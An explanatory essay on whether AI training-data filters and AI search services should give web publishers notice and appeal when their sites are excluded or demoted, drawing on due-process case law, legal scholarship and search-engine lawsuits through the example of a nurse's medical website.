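# Notice and appeal for publishers that AI training filters and AI search exclude or rank lower

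## How websites are filtered out of AI systems, and what due process means

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, use other people's web pages in two ways. Developers train the models on huge collections of text, mostly copied from the web. Many of the products also search the web to answer a question and write the answer from the pages they fetch, which is known as AI search. Training filters, the rules and models that decide which web pages enter the training data, remove most of what a developer collects, and an AI search service links to only a few sources per answer. Publishers (anyone who makes content available on the web, from newspapers to bloggers) seldom learn that they were excluded or ranked lower, and usually have nobody to ask. Whether AI companies owe them a warning, an explanation and a way to object is a question about due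 process, the legal term for fair procedure in decisions that harm someone.

Suppose a retired nurse in Cardiff runs a website with sixty pages about pelvic floor problems after childbirth. She uses a free blogging platform, has translated a dozen of the pages into Welsh, and lets local clinics copy her exercise leaflet onto their websites. Her information is accurate, and she would like AI systems to use it.

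### The route into training data

Many developers start from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has collected copies of web pages since 2008 and gives them away, at more than two billion pages per crawl. Common Crawl cites a 2024 Mozilla Foundation study which found that at least 64% of 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023 had trained on filtered versions of its archive. The archive is a sample. According to Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the crawler, CCBot, generally takes a random subset of a site's pages and not the whole site. Which addresses get priority depends partly on a score called harmonic centrality. For a site $v$ it is

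$$H(v) = \sum_{u \neq v} \frac{1}{d(v,u)}$$

where $d(v,u)$ counts the links on the shortest path between $v$ and another site $u$. A site one link away adds 1 to the score, and a site four links away adds a quarter. Links from a few clinics won't take the nurse far up that ranking.

A publisher can see the Common Crawl step better than any other. She can look up her site's address in Common Crawl's public index and offer the crawler a sitemap. She can also look for visits from its crawler, CCBot, in her server logs if her platform shows them, though most free platforms don't. Her site's score is harder to find because Common Crawl's lookup page covers only domains that have reached the top 1,000. Everyone else has to download rank files of several gigabytes each.

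The developer takes over from there. The most fully documented recent case is Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its filters along with the model. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes starting with 252.6 billion documents from 104 Common Crawl snapshots and first removing addresses on a blocklist of spam and adult sites. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023), which covers the training data for an earlier model from Abu Dhabi, describes merging existing blocklists into one of 4.6 million domains. It reports that commonly used lists wrongly included popular blogging platforms, and warns that rules that look for particular words can easily block medical and legal pages. A single entry for the nurse's blogging platform removes all sixty of her pages, and she can't write about her subject without words that an obscenity filter is likely to contain. Whoever added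 the entry made the decision, possibly years ago and for a purpose that had nothing to do with AI. She sees no sign of it unless the developer has published the list and she thinks to search it.

The next filters are rules that a program can check without understanding what the page is about. Olmo 3's makers dropped documents that were too short or too long, had too many symbols, or repeated themselves. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, give exact cut-offs for FineWeb, a public dataset from Hugging Face. They removed a page if 12% or fewer of its lines ended in punctuation, or if at least 67% of its lines were shorter than 30 characters. They found the cut-offs by comparing statistics from a better and a worse collection of pages, then kept the filters that most improved small test models. This evidence shows only that the rules work on average. The nurse's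 checklist of warning signs fails both tests because its lines are short and have no full stops.

Language detection makes one of the largest cuts. FineWeb's developers kept pages that a language classifier scored at 0.65 or more for English. *FineWeb2* (2025) reports that only about 40% of documents passed, and describes a multilingual dataset built from the other 60%. An English-only collection therefore excludes the Welsh pages, which is correct by its own standard. Olmo 3's developers had 38.8 billion documents left after applying the blocklist, the rules and the language check. If their crawl had about the same share of English as FineWeb's (a rough assumption), the blocklist and the rules removed roughly three in five of the English documents.

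The next step removes duplicates. In the Olmo 3 pool, exact copies made up 67% of what remained, and removing them along with near-copies and repeated passages left 9.7 billion documents. Most of this hurts nobody, since crawlers fetch the same page repeatedly, but it matters when several sites carry the same text. Olmo 3 kept the most recently crawled of a group of near-copies, and FineWeb kept one at random. Neither rule depends on who wrote the text, so the model may be trained on a clinic's copy of the nurse's leaflet and not on the original.

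The last filter is a quality classifier, a model that scores each page so that developers can drop low-scoring pages or include fewer of them. Olmo 3's developers sorted pages into 24 topics and ranked each page in 20 tiers against others on its topic, so the nurse's page is compared with other health pages, not with encyclopedias. Hugging Face's FineWeb-Edu, a stricter version of its FineWeb collection, keeps only pages that score at least 3 on a 0-to-5 scale of educational value, whatever their topic. That left 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Developers can also design the score to penalise certain genres. *MoganBert-TR* (2026) describes a Turkish model whose developers calibrated their scores so that advertising, property listings and search-optimised pages would stay below 3.

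Olmo 3's training mix contains about 3.15 billion web documents, or one in eighty of those crawled. That ratio overstates the odds of exclusion because the crawls visited pages repeatedly. The mix contains roughly a third of the 9.7 billion documents that survived cleaning, which is a better guess at a page's odds of inclusion after that stage.

No one considered the nurse's site individually at any of these steps. Engineers picked thresholds, and programs applied them to billions of pages. With some technical skill, she could download Olmo 3's classifier and score her own pages. Commercial developers rarely allow this, and Penedo and colleagues describe curation methods as closely guarded trade secrets. None of these published pipelines has a step for contacting a site's owner. Olmo 3's web data stops at the end of 2024, about a year before the model's release, so a page she improved in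 2025 could count only towards a later model.

### The route into an AI answer

AI search starts from an index, a searchable stored copy of the web. To appear in AI Overviews (the summaries above Google's search results) or AI Mode (its conversational search), a page must be in Google's index and eligible to appear with a snippet, the short extract under a link. The site's owner must also not have opted out of the AI features. The owner can check all of this in Search Console, Google's free dashboard for site owners. The opt-out setting, *Search generative AI control*, includes every site by default, and excluding a site does not affect its place in ordinary search. Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google Search Console Generative AI Performance Report & AI Control Live* on 1 September that owners everywhere now had the setting.

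Being eligible for Google's AI answers gets a publisher very little. When someone asks about leaking urine on a run six months after giving birth, Google's system generates several related searches, perhaps on exercises, support devices and when to see a doctor. Google calls this query fan-out. Its ordinary ranking systems fetch pages for each search, so whatever hurts a whole site in ordinary search is likely to hurt it in AI answers too. The cause might be a manual action, a penalty that a human reviewer applies and Google reports to the owner. Or it might be an algorithmic demotion, a loss of ranking that an automated system produces without any person deciding about the site. In that case the owner gets no message. Services may also use a trust score, an estimate of how reliable a site or page is.

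A model then writes the answer from the fetched pages and links to some of them. In a passage quoted by Search Engine Land, Google warns site owners that a page can meet every requirement and still not appear. No person chooses the links, and asking the same question twice may well produce different ones.

The nurse can see only the outcome. Search Console shows her clicks and impressions (appearances of her links) from AI features, along with her impression share, which is how often AI answers to a group of related queries included a link to her site. If the share is 2%, she knows that AI answers to those queries rarely link to her site, but not whether the cause is a site-wide signal, the ranking or the final selection. Google accepts feedback on the control but says it generally can't act on individual submissions. It directs site owners to a community forum if they have questions about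 how their site appears.

OpenAI gives the nurse less information about how ChatGPT's search treats her site. Its *Publishers and Developers* FAQ says that any public website can appear, and advises owners not to block its crawler, OAI-SearchBot. OpenAI also gets some addresses from third-party search providers, so another company's index can affect what ChatGPT finds. The nurse can count the visitors ChatGPT sends, because OpenAI tags its links. The FAQ has no entry on how ranking works or how to contest it.

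Operators, the businesses that build their own assistants on a developer's model, can also exclude a publisher, because they can often give the search tool a list of sites to use or avoid. A hospital's staff might have good reasons to limit its chatbot to the hospital's own pages and the national health service's, and no reason to tell the publisher. She would see no visitors from the chatbot, but she would also see none if nobody had asked it about her subject. Readers can influence the results too. Google's *New ways to find your favorite sources and original content* extended to AI answers a feature that highlights links from sites a reader has picked.

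### Distinctions that change what an owner can ask for

Training and retrieval (fetching pages to answer a question) are separate systems with separate controls. OpenAI lets a site block GPTBot, its training crawler, and still admit OAI-SearchBot, and Google also has separate controls for AI search and training. A page that no model was trained on can therefore still appear in an AI answer. After a successful complaint, a search service can restore a page within days and consider it for every later question, but a developer can't add a page to a model it has already trained without further training.

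A blocklist entry has a date and a rule behind it, and whoever maintains the list can delete it. A page's ranking, however, also depends on other pages. The nurse's page may drop because a hospital rewrote its own page and made it better than hers, in which case there is no error to correct and nobody to blame. Classifiers make removal and demotion harder to tell apart, because a cutoff score turns a small difference between pages into the complete removal of one of them.

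It also matters whether a person made the decision or a program produced a score, though the two overlap. A reviewer who takes manual action against a site knows which site it affects and why. A classifier's score comes without reasons, but people chose its training examples and threshold. Software applies a blocklist, but the list records earlier human judgements. The useful test is whether anyone made a decision about the particular site, because only then does a reason already exist that someone could give the publisher.

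A false exclusion is the removal or demotion of a page or site that meets the filter's own stated standard. If an adult-content list includes the nurse's site, that is clearly a false exclusion. The checklist case is harder to classify because the filter applied the punctuation rule as written, but excluded the kind of good text its makers wanted to keep. Demotions often have no published standard to judge them by.

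### What due process consists of

Lawyers break due process into parts. For the nurse, notice would mean learning that a service had dropped her site, and reasons would mean learning which rule or score caused it. A chance to answer would let her point out that the site is medical. An impartial decider would be someone outside the team responsible for the filter, and a remedy would put the site back. The parts depend on each other. Notice without reasons would leave her guessing, as the impression share does now, and she can't appeal a decision she never heard about.

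In the United States, due process is a constitutional right that binds governments. The Fifth Amendment restrains federal agencies and the Fourteenth restrains the states, but neither applies to a private company choosing its training data. A duty on an AI developer or a search service has to come from a statute, a contract or the company's own practice. The law can impose such a duty. Search Engine Journal reported in August 2026 that UK regulators now require Google to let sites leave its AI features without leaving search. That requirement helps publishers that want to opt out, but not a nurse who wants her site included. Contracts help publishers with bargaining power. A newspaper that licenses its archive can negotiate terms about how a developer uses it, but the nurse has no contract. Most of the protection she has today comes from voluntary practices, which companies can withdraw.

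The constitutional cases are still useful, because courts have spent decades working out how much procedure a decision deserves. The standard test comes from a dispute about disability benefits. The government told George Eldridge, who had qualified on grounds of chronic anxiety and back strain, that his payments would end, and it stopped them before he had a hearing. He sued and lost. Justice Lewis Powell (1976), in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, wrote for the Supreme Court that due process calls for "such procedural protections as the particular situation demands", and named three things to weigh:

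1. the private interest that the decision affects;
2. the risk of a wrong decision under the existing procedure, and how far extra safeguards would reduce it;
3. the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of those safeguards.

People often compress this into an inequality, though the Court did not. If $V$ is what a wrong decision costs the person, $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the chances of error without and with the extra safeguard, and $C$ is what the safeguard costs per case, then it is worth having when

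$$V \times (p_0 - p_1) > C$$

The middle term matters most, because an appeal is not justified if it would fail to catch the errors, however common they are, or if errors hardly occur, however serious the loss.

The realistic burden of hearing appeals from websites is the number of owners who would object, multiplied by the cost of answering each. No court would measure it by the time needed to review every excluded document, which for the 6.5 billion cleaned documents left out of Olmo 3's final mix would be about 55,000 working years at one minute each. Mathews v. Eldridge concerned hearings for people who ask for them, and a publisher would complain once about a whole site, not separately about each page. The burden also depends heavily on whether a channel to the owners exists. Google has one in Search Console, but a developer that trains on Common Crawl doesn't know who owns the sites.

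Eldridge still received notice, a summary of the evidence and a chance to reply in writing before the government acted. He could have a full hearing afterwards, with back payment if he won. The Court let the government act first and hear him later partly because back payment could make up for most of the loss. That reasoning applies poorly to websites, because a search service can restore the nurse's ranking but not the readers she missed in the meantime, and a developer can at most promise to look at her site again for its next dataset.

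The parties also disagreed about how to measure error. Among disputed decisions that people pursued to a hearing, 58.6% were reversed, but reversals made up only 3.3% of all decisions. Powell thought neither number settled the matter, and wrote that procedure should fit the general run of cases and not the rare exceptions. Applied to filters that handle billions of pages, that principle works against small sites, which are nearly always the exceptions.

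## The case for a right to notice and appeal

Powell's point about rare exceptions assumes that one wrong decision has little to do with the next, a fair assumption for officials reading disability files. Danielle Citron, a law professor, argued in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that software is different because a program repeats its mistake in every similar case. She was writing about American agencies that had handed decisions over to computers. Colorado's benefits system, for example, had caseworkers ask whether homeless people on food stamps were beggars, though neither federal nor state policy called for the question. Somebody had in effect written a new rule into the program that claimants couldn't see, and the system kept no record of how it reached its decisions.

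Citron's complaint about the Mathews test is partly arithmetical. An expert who can take a program apart and explain a decision may cost far more than one claimant stands to lose, so a court that weighs the single case will refuse to require one. But once the expert finds the fault, correcting it helps everyone the program judges afterwards, at almost no further cost. Let $F$ be the one-off cost of finding and fixing the fault, and $N$ the number of later cases the program will decide. With $V$, $p_0$ and $p_1$ as before, the comparison becomes

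$$N \times V \times (p_0 - p_1) > F$$

Citron contrasts this with a 1975 case about schoolchildren facing suspension, where each additional pupil would have needed another hearing, so the cost would have grown with the benefit.

Recovering the nurse's sixty pages would never justify a week of an engineer's time. Fixing the filter might, if her complaint revealed that a punctuation rule was excluding checklists on every health site. However, the formula overstates the benefit of correcting quality classifiers. Deleting a bad blocklist entry has no downside, but lowering a classifier's threshold to admit the checklists also admits some junk. That reduces the benefit, and somebody has to decide how much junk to accept in exchange for good checklists.

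### How the argument reached private companies

Later writers extended the argument from agencies to companies with little change. A company scores people in secret, and the score affects whether they can borrow, work or sell. The score is sometimes wrong. The people scored often know something that would show the mistake, and nobody else is likely to bring it up. So the company should tell them and let them respond. These writers want lawmakers to impose that duty because the reasons for hearing people before cutting off their income are much the same whether an agency or a company does it.

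*The Scored Society* (Citron and Pasquale, 2014) makes the case for notice and appeal using American credit scores, whose formulas are trade secrets. It cites a study of 500,000 credit files in which 29% of consumers had scores that differed by at least 50 points between the three main credit bureaus. Citron and Pasquale take this as a sign that the scores are substantially arbitrary. Another possible explanation is that the bureaus hold different records on the same person. A footnote in the paper supports this, reporting that about 70% of the spread remained after the bureaus adopted a shared scoring system. If that explanation is right, most of the disagreement came from the records, not the formula. That strengthens the case for hearing from consumers, who can correct a record, and weakens the case for publishing the formula.

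A low credit score can also help cause the default it predicts, because it makes borrowing more expensive. Something similar could happen to a demoted website, since fewer visitors probably means fewer people linking to it, and links help determine which sites a crawler or search engine prioritises.

Rory Van Loo, a law professor at Boston University who studied how Amazon, Facebook, Airbnb and Google handle disputes, comes closest to describing the position of publishers. His *Federal Rules of Platform Procedure* (2020) describes a company that falls from page one of Google's results to page four. He writes that Google's silence leaves the company unable to know "whether it dropped on the merits or out of punishment". He also says that a business has to search for itself to learn of a demotion. That is an overstatement for manual actions, but it describes algorithmic demotions well.

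Van Loo then applies the three Mathews factors to platforms. He readily finds a significant private interest, because a site that Google drops becomes nearly invisible. He considers the burden manageable because large platforms already run complaint systems, an online form costs little, and banks and credit bureaus have prospered under similar duties.

His evidence on error is much thinner. He concedes that there is too little information about how platforms' dispute processes perform overall, and relies on anecdotes, a former Amazon employee's account of inconsistent rulings, and research finding that Google showed women advertisements for lower-paying jobs than it showed men. These are reasons to suspect error, but they don't measure how often a search engine demotes a site that deserved its place. The middle term of the inequality can't be assessed without some estimate of that frequency.

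Citron gives a better reason to expect errors to lean toward excluding too much. She notes that if software lets a terrorist board a plane, officials will study it, but if it mistakes a four-year-old for a terrorist, probably nobody will check whether it flags too many people. Training filters have a similar problem. Developers can test whether junk that got through made a model worse, but a good page that was filtered out leaves no trace, so they will tend to tighten filters more readily than they loosen them. Complaints from publishers would supply some of the missing information, even if most of the complaints turned out to be wrong.

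### What a publisher knows that a filter doesn't

An appeal does more good when the person appealing can add information. A disability claimant can tell the agency things about her condition that aren't in its file. The nurse can add information too, for some kinds of mistake. She knows that she is a nurse, that she wrote the leaflet the clinic copied, and, if an intruder once filled her site with gambling links, when she removed them. A filter can't reliably determine any of this from the page.

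A quality classifier, however, judges the text, which it already has. If it scores her checklist too low, she can only say that the checklist is good, and any careful reader could say the same. She has a stake in the decision but no special knowledge. For this kind of mistake, the argument supports having someone look again, but not letting the owner make her case.

To appeal, a publisher also needs to know why her site was excluded or ranked lower. According to Citron, American case law requires adequate notice to cover the issues to be decided, the evidence and the way the agency decides. To make such notice possible for automated systems, Citron proposed audit trails that permanently record the facts and rules behind each decision. She also worried that people hearing appeals would tend to trust what a computer told them. She proposed training reviewers about that tendency and requiring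 them to explain in writing how far they had relied on the computer. A reviewer at a search company would be similarly tempted to trust a low trust score over a publisher's objection.

In 1975 Henry Friendly, a federal judge, listed eleven elements that a hearing might include. *Big Data and Due Process* (Crawford and Schultz, 2014) shortens that list for data systems. It drops the right to call witnesses as too cumbersome but keeps an unbiased tribunal, access to the evidence, a record and a statement of reasons. Crawford and Schultz also point out that firms selling predictions have a financial interest in some of the results. An AI search service that answers questions itself competes for readers with the pages it draws on, so its own staff are not ideal judges of whether it treated a page fairly. Van Loo would add an appeals body outside the company.

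All of these works predate AI search, so applying them to it takes some care. Citron and Pasquale divide scoring into gathering data, calculating a score, passing the score on, and using it, and they want different rights at each stage. They argue that people should be able to inspect and correct the data gathered about them. For the nurse, that would mean seeing the stored copy of her pages and any label attached to her site, such as "adult". They also argue that a company that passes on a score should notify the person it describes. An equivalent rule for websites would matter because a demotion in one company's index can carry over to another company's answers.

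An AI search service that links to six pages when it answers a question can't notify the owners of the thousands it passed over, and most of them would have nothing to complain about. Notice only makes sense for something that lasts from one question to the next, such as a site-wide demotion, a label or a low trust score.

Giving publishers reasons is harder still, because the reasons would also help spammers. Citron and Pasquale suggest letting consumers test hypothetical changes to their credit history to see how their score responds. They dismiss the worry that borrowers would game the system, partly because the signals used in credit are hard to fake. But they contrast credit with search, where they accept that someone could build networks of fake links if Google's signals became public. Interactive testing would explain more to a publisher than the rest of their proposal, but their defense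 of it is weakest for search. A service could still tell a site's owner that the site was demoted and which page or fact led to the demotion, without revealing its weights, though even this would show a spammer which trick had failed.

### From people to businesses

Some of this literature already concerns businesses. Citron's examples include small firms that software classified as ineligible for federal contracts, and many of Van Loo's are merchants whom Amazon removed, sometimes because of a rival's false accusation. A shopkeeper who loses their livelihood because of a mistake is in much the same position as an employee who does. The arguments about income and accuracy also apply fairly easily to publishers.

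The argument from privacy doesn't carry over to publishers. *Big Data and Due Process* proposes rights against firms that use personal data to assign attributes or categories to an individual, such as a health insurer that predicts an illness and refuses cover. A classifier's rating of a page about pelvic floor exercises is not a prediction about the nurse. Crawford and Schultz also want more process for more serious decisions, ranking health and law enforcement near the top and advertising near the bottom. Most publishers' interest in being found seems closer to advertising.

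Another argument for notice is that people may want to know why something happened to them even when the answer changes nothing. This is plausible for someone who has spent years on a website, but much less persuasive for a company that runs hundreds of sites about one product.

Friendly also thought that taking something away from a person was more serious than refusing a request. By that reasoning, an established site that suddenly vanishes has a stronger claim than a new one that never ranked. But he warned that the cost of protecting the undeserving would probably come "out of the pockets of the deserving". The site owners with the most reason to appeal a ranking, and the most practice at it, are those who make a living from rankings. If a search company had to answer all of them, it might well spend less time on the nurse's case.

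Van Loo addresses a related objection, that elaborate procedure rewards sophisticated players. He proposes a simple process that is free for individuals and small businesses and has a human adjudicator for cases that are important or subtle enough. This would help the nurse file an appeal, but it would not discourage the mattress company from filing four hundred appeals.

Van Loo also proposes opening the procedure to people who have no account or contract with the platform, which would help her more directly. His example is the publisher of a medical handbook. Amazon was selling counterfeits of the book, some printed so poorly that a 7 in a drug dose could look like a 1. The publisher had wanted to stay independent of Amazon, but eventually let Amazon become its wholesaler because it saw no other way to stop the fakes. A publisher that an AI service reads but has no agreement with is in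 a similar position.

### When publishers can't go elsewhere

A narrower version of the argument would require due process only from services that businesses can't avoid. For search, it goes back at least to Oren Bracha and Frank Pasquale's *Federal Search Commission?* (2008), which argued that competition was unlikely to stop search engines from manipulating results. *Even Under Kind Masters* (2021), from the American advocacy group Public Knowledge, argues that dominant platforms should give users an impartial decision-maker and decisions based on facts and known rules. It proposes identifying dominant platforms by the tests that US telecoms regulators use, as well as by how important the platform is and how badly it can hurt a user.

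Van Loo's position moved a little in this direction. The 2020 draft already exempted small and emerging platforms to avoid burdening them. The abstract of the published version, Van Loo (2021), added that the case holds if the largest platforms "face limited competition". The UK's regime for dominant services and parts of EU law follow similar reasoning.

The reasoning is that a company that treats people unfairly normally loses them to a rival, so the law needs to step in only where they have no rival to go to. This works reasonably well for Amazon's merchants but badly for excluded publishers, because a publisher that a service has already dropped can't threaten to leave. Readers could punish the service by switching, but they would first have to notice that a page was missing. So competition would do little to make a service careful about exclusions, even in a market with ten equal rivals.

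Competition limits the damage from wrongful exclusion when AI services make their mistakes independently. Suppose, for illustration, that four services each wrongly exclude 5% of good sites. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all four exclude the same good site is $0.05^4$, or one in 160,000. If all four consult the same blocklist and it accounts for their mistakes, the chance is 5%, and having four services helps nobody. Citron and Pasquale mention a version of this worry about lending, where a single national score replaced the varied judgement of local loan officers and lenders then all made the same mistakes.

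By that measure, market share is only a rough guide to who owes publishers notice and appeal. Google qualifies easily. But a shared blocklist with no revenue may shut a site out of more AI systems than a mid-sized chatbot company could, and a test based on market dominance would probably miss it. Public Knowledge's other criteria, importance and seriousness of harm, would work better here.

Even in the narrow version, an appeal only corrects mistakes. A dominant service with an excellent appeals process would still decide who gets read. Van Loo (2022) agreed with critics that resolving disputes does little by itself to address platforms' wider harms to society, and pointed to his work on break-ups, monitoring by regulators and compulsory data-sharing.

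### Whether the argument reaches training filters

Two tax cases that Citron cites help show when a hearing is due. In 1908 the Supreme Court held that property owners in Denver were entitled to a hearing over a special tax that depended on facts about each of them. In 1915 it refused a hearing over a tax increase that applied to all property owners, because not everyone can have a direct say in a rule that affects so many people. A blocklist entry resembles the special tax, since it names a site and somebody had a reason for adding it. FineWeb's punctuation cut-off resembles the general increase because it applies to every page, so the nurse has no accusation to answer.

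Crawford and Schultz's proposal has the same difficulty, because it relies on notice just before a firm acts on someone. *Algorithmic due process*, a reader's notes on this literature, observes that a consumer knows when a lender has turned her down, but targeted advertising has no obvious moment of decision, so a regulator would have to monitor it instead. Most training filters resemble targeted advertising in this respect.

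It is also unclear what a publisher would gain from a successful appeal. Suppose the nurse gets her site off the list and all sixty pages enter the next model's training data. In a mix the size of Olmo 3's, they would together make up about one in every 52 million documents. The model's answers would probably be the same, and she would have no more readers than before. Under Mathews, $V$ for one site and one model is close to zero, and almost any procedure costs more than that.

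An appeal does more good when many developers reuse a list, as the RefinedWeb team did when it merged existing ones. A wrong entry then causes a loss with each model, and perhaps in search products as well, but correcting it still takes a single deletion. Citron's formula applies again, with $N$ now counting the systems that copy the entry. So the duty to hear an appeal belongs more with the list's maintainer than with any one developer using it.

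For general rules, Citron wanted agencies to publish their code, test it against cases with known right answers, and set up boards where affected people could comment on the design, instead of holding hearings. For a training filter, the test cases might include a medical checklist with no full stops and a page of verse, and publishers could submit more. Van Loo's suggestion of group claims would also fit, because the same entry excluded everyone's pages on the nurse's blogging platform and one complaint could cover them all.

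Audit trails would also make a modest form of notice possible. A developer that can't write to site owners could still record which filter removed each document and let owners look up their own web addresses. For Olmo 3's 252.6 billion crawled documents, a one-byte code for each would take up about 250 gigabytes in addition to the list of addresses. The nurse would have to know the lookup existed, and a developer that treats its filters as trade secrets would have to be willing to run it.

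## The case that choosing sources is an editorial judgment

Even a developer with nothing to hide might refuse to run that lookup. A doctor who hands a patient one leaflet owes no explanation to the people who wrote the others, and a columnist needn't say why she left a book unread. On this view, an AI company that passes over the nurse's pages has taken nothing from her. George Eldridge was entitled to his benefits for as long as he stayed disabled, but no law or contract entitles a website to readers, so the nurse has no interest to weigh under the Mathews test.

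### Appeals need a right answer

The American law professor James Grimmelmann worked out much of this argument in *Some Skepticism About Search Neutrality* (2010), when Google's critics wanted a law requiring "search neutrality", or even-handed treatment of websites. He found eight meanings of the phrase and thought none of them would make sensible law. A search engine has to guess what someone wants from a few typed words, and two people who type the same words often want different things, so a regulator would have no correct list of results to compare with the real one.

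One complaint came from Foundem, a price-comparison site that had ranked higher on Yahoo than on Google. Eric Goldman's *Grimmelmann on “Search Neutrality”* (2011) collects passages in which Grimmelmann asks why anyone should assume that Yahoo was right, when Google's low ranking could as easily have been correct.

Grimmelmann was arguing against neutrality, but appeals have the same problem. If the nurse complains that a service ranks her page tenth, whoever hears the complaint needs to know where the page belongs but can offer only a second opinion. Moving her page up moves someone else's down, and that owner could then file the same complaint. Engineers also keep revising the ranking, and the revision that lowered her page may have improved the results.

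The argument is much weaker when a decision applies a stated rule. If a filter wrongly excludes a publisher's site as pornography, anyone who looks at the site can see the mistake, whereas nobody can prove that a page deserves to rank third.

### Whose interests count

Grimmelmann's 2013 column in Communications of the ACM, *What to Do About Google?*, compares three ways of thinking about a search engine. If it is a conduit, like a telephone network, it should carry everyone fairly. If it is an editor, it can publish what it likes. Grimmelmann preferred to treat it as an adviser, like a hotel concierge, whose first duty is to the guest. His example is a grand French restaurant that falls from the top of the results for places to eat nearby. A law that restored its rank would please the owner but hinder people who wanted a grilled cheese sandwich.

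AI search fits the concierge comparison better than a page of links does, because the reader gets one answer. Someone who asks about leaking urine while running wants sound advice, and if the hospital's page supplies it, she loses nothing when the nurse's page is left out. The nurse loses a reader, but on this view she had no claim to that reader.

Grimmelmann (2014), in *Speech Engines Goes Gold*, summarised his law review article *Speech Engines* as allowing regulation against dishonesty, though not over disagreements about the right results. By dishonesty he means a company deliberately showing results that it believes are less relevant than others it knows of. An AI search company would do this if it favoured publishers it had licensing deals with while scoring other pages higher. Readers couldn't detect that, and publishers could only suspect it. The proof would be in the company's records,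 so Grimmelmann's theory gives a reason to keep those records and let an outsider inspect them, but much less reason to let every publisher argue their case.

*Google's Spam Policy Change Shows the Costs of DMA Compliance*, published in September 2026 by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argues that European law can harm readers. It concerns a policy that let Google demote a respected site for hosting low-quality outside material, such as a medical site with a casino page. Google loosened the policy in Europe after the European Commission began investigating whether it was fair to publishers. The paper warns that readers there may now see more spam.

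That is a prediction, published about a week after Google's announcement. The evidence about earlier changes is mixed. ITIF reports that traffic to hotel websites fell by more than 10% after Google removed hotel features to comply with the same EU law, which suggests that rules meant to help businesses can hurt them. It also cites a 2025 survey in which 33% of European consumers said online search had got worse since the law took effect, but it gives no figure for people outside Europe, so readers can't separate the law's effect from that of other changes. In any case, ITIF objects to limits on what Google may demote. Google could have kept the policy if it had only had to tell the medical site which page caused the trouble.

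### Whether competition corrects bad selection

If a service picks poor sources, its answers get worse and readers leave. *First Amendment Protection for Search Engine Search Results* (Volokh and Falk, 2012), which Google commissioned, argued that the market would punish skewed results because users could easily switch to another search engine. Manne and Wright put the burden of proof on advocates of regulation, who they wrote had largely skipped whether search bias reflects any market failure.

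Google's critics answered that it was too dominant for this to work. Grimmelmann's own column put Google's share of searches at two-thirds in the United States and more than 90% in many European countries. A post on the legal blog Balkinization (2009) predicted that Google would attribute Foundem's low ranking to neutral practices, and objected that outsiders could not check. In testimony to Congress, Frank Pasquale argued that search engines should have the same carrier-like duties they wanted for telecoms and cable companies.

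Dominance may matter less here than either side supposed, because readers who don't notice a missing page have no reason to switch services, even if switching is easy. The answers are also not much worse if a service wrongly drops one good health site in twenty and the other nineteen cover the same ground. Someone who thinks only readers' interests count can accept this, but more competition won't remedy any grievance the dropped site has.

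### Three lawsuits against search engines

In the United States, the argument can also be made under the First Amendment, which limits government control of speech. The amendment has no force in Wales, where the nurse lives, but many of the companies that might pass over her site are American and could invoke it against an American statute. The Supreme Court has applied it to decisions about what to publish. In 1974 the Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from political candidates they had criticised, and in 1995 it let the organisers of a Boston parade exclude a gay-pride group.

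Volokh and Falk reasoned that a search engine also selects and arranges other people's material. Software does the sorting, but engineers decided what it should look for, and they chose to count links from other sites because they judged that links indicate a page's value. They argued that a company keeps its First Amendment protection even if it describes its method as objective. They cite *Blatty v. New York Times*, a California case over a book missing from the paper's bestseller list. The paper had said that it compiled the list from computer-processed sales at about 2,000 bookstores, and the lawsuit still failed. A publisher who proved that an AI company had misapplied its own formula might also lose.

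They could also cite *Search King v. Google*. Search King sold advertising on websites that ranked highly in Google, and Google lowered the rankings of Search King's sites, saying that such sales undermined its system. Search King sued for interference with its business contracts. Martin Samson's *Search King, Inc. v. Google Technology, Inc.* describes the January 2003 order in which an Oklahoma federal court refused to make Google restore the rankings. The court called a PageRank, Google's score for a page, an opinion that nobody could prove false, and wrote that Google "owes no duty to rank" any site. It dismissed the suit that May.

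Google admitted in the case that it had deliberately set the score below what its normal algorithm would have produced. Today that would count as a manual action, so the court gave full protection to a penalty that someone had chosen for one company and could easily have explained. Techdirt's *Judge Dismisses Suit Against Google* (2003) reports that Search King's owner complained after losing that the company had been "accused, judged and executed without so much as a notice of intent". That complaint was about procedure, but Search King had sued to get its ranking back, which Google had already restored in November 2002, according to Pinsent Masons' *Google wins search rankings case*.

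A post from the time, Princeton CITP's *No Injunction for SearchKing* (2003), objected that page rankings don't necessarily reflect any person's judgement. That is a fair objection to calling an algorithmic demotion an opinion, but it doesn't fit Search King's case, because somebody at Google had decided to lower the score.

In *Zhang v. Baidu.com Inc.* (2014), New York residents who wrote in support of democracy in China sought $16 million from the Chinese search company for blocking their work from its results in the United States. Judge Jesse Furman dismissed the suit, holding that they were asking a court to punish editorial choices about politics. He distinguished the case from the Supreme Court's 1994 *Turner* decision, which gave cable companies weaker protection when the government made them carry local stations. A cable company could physically stop a channel from reaching a home,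 but Baidu couldn't keep anything off the internet, and readers could find the same articles through Google or Bing.

Furman thought there was a strong argument that the First Amendment protects search results from most regulation, but he did not decide the question. Baidu won because its opponents themselves said that it had deliberately disfavoured their politics. He also left open whether antitrust law could apply to search engines, and whether a company could be liable for false statements about its methods. The decision is therefore an awkward precedent for training filters. FineWeb's punctuation rule isn't based on any opinion about pelvic floor exercises, so a developer would find it harder to describe the nurse's exclusion as a political or editorial choice, though she would also find it harder to say what the developer did wrong.

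The third case went partly against Google. In September 2014, Google removed from its search results all the websites of e-ventures, a company that helped clients rank higher in search, after an analyst had looked at more than 350 of them. e-ventures sued, alleging that Google wanted to protect its advertising revenue. A Florida federal court let the case continue, in a ruling quoted by Josh Blackman (2016) in *Federal Court Holds Google's Decision to Remove Site From Listing is Not Protected*. The court accepted that the order of search results is pure opinion, but held that Google's reason for the removal, that e-ventures had broken its policies, could be proved true or false.

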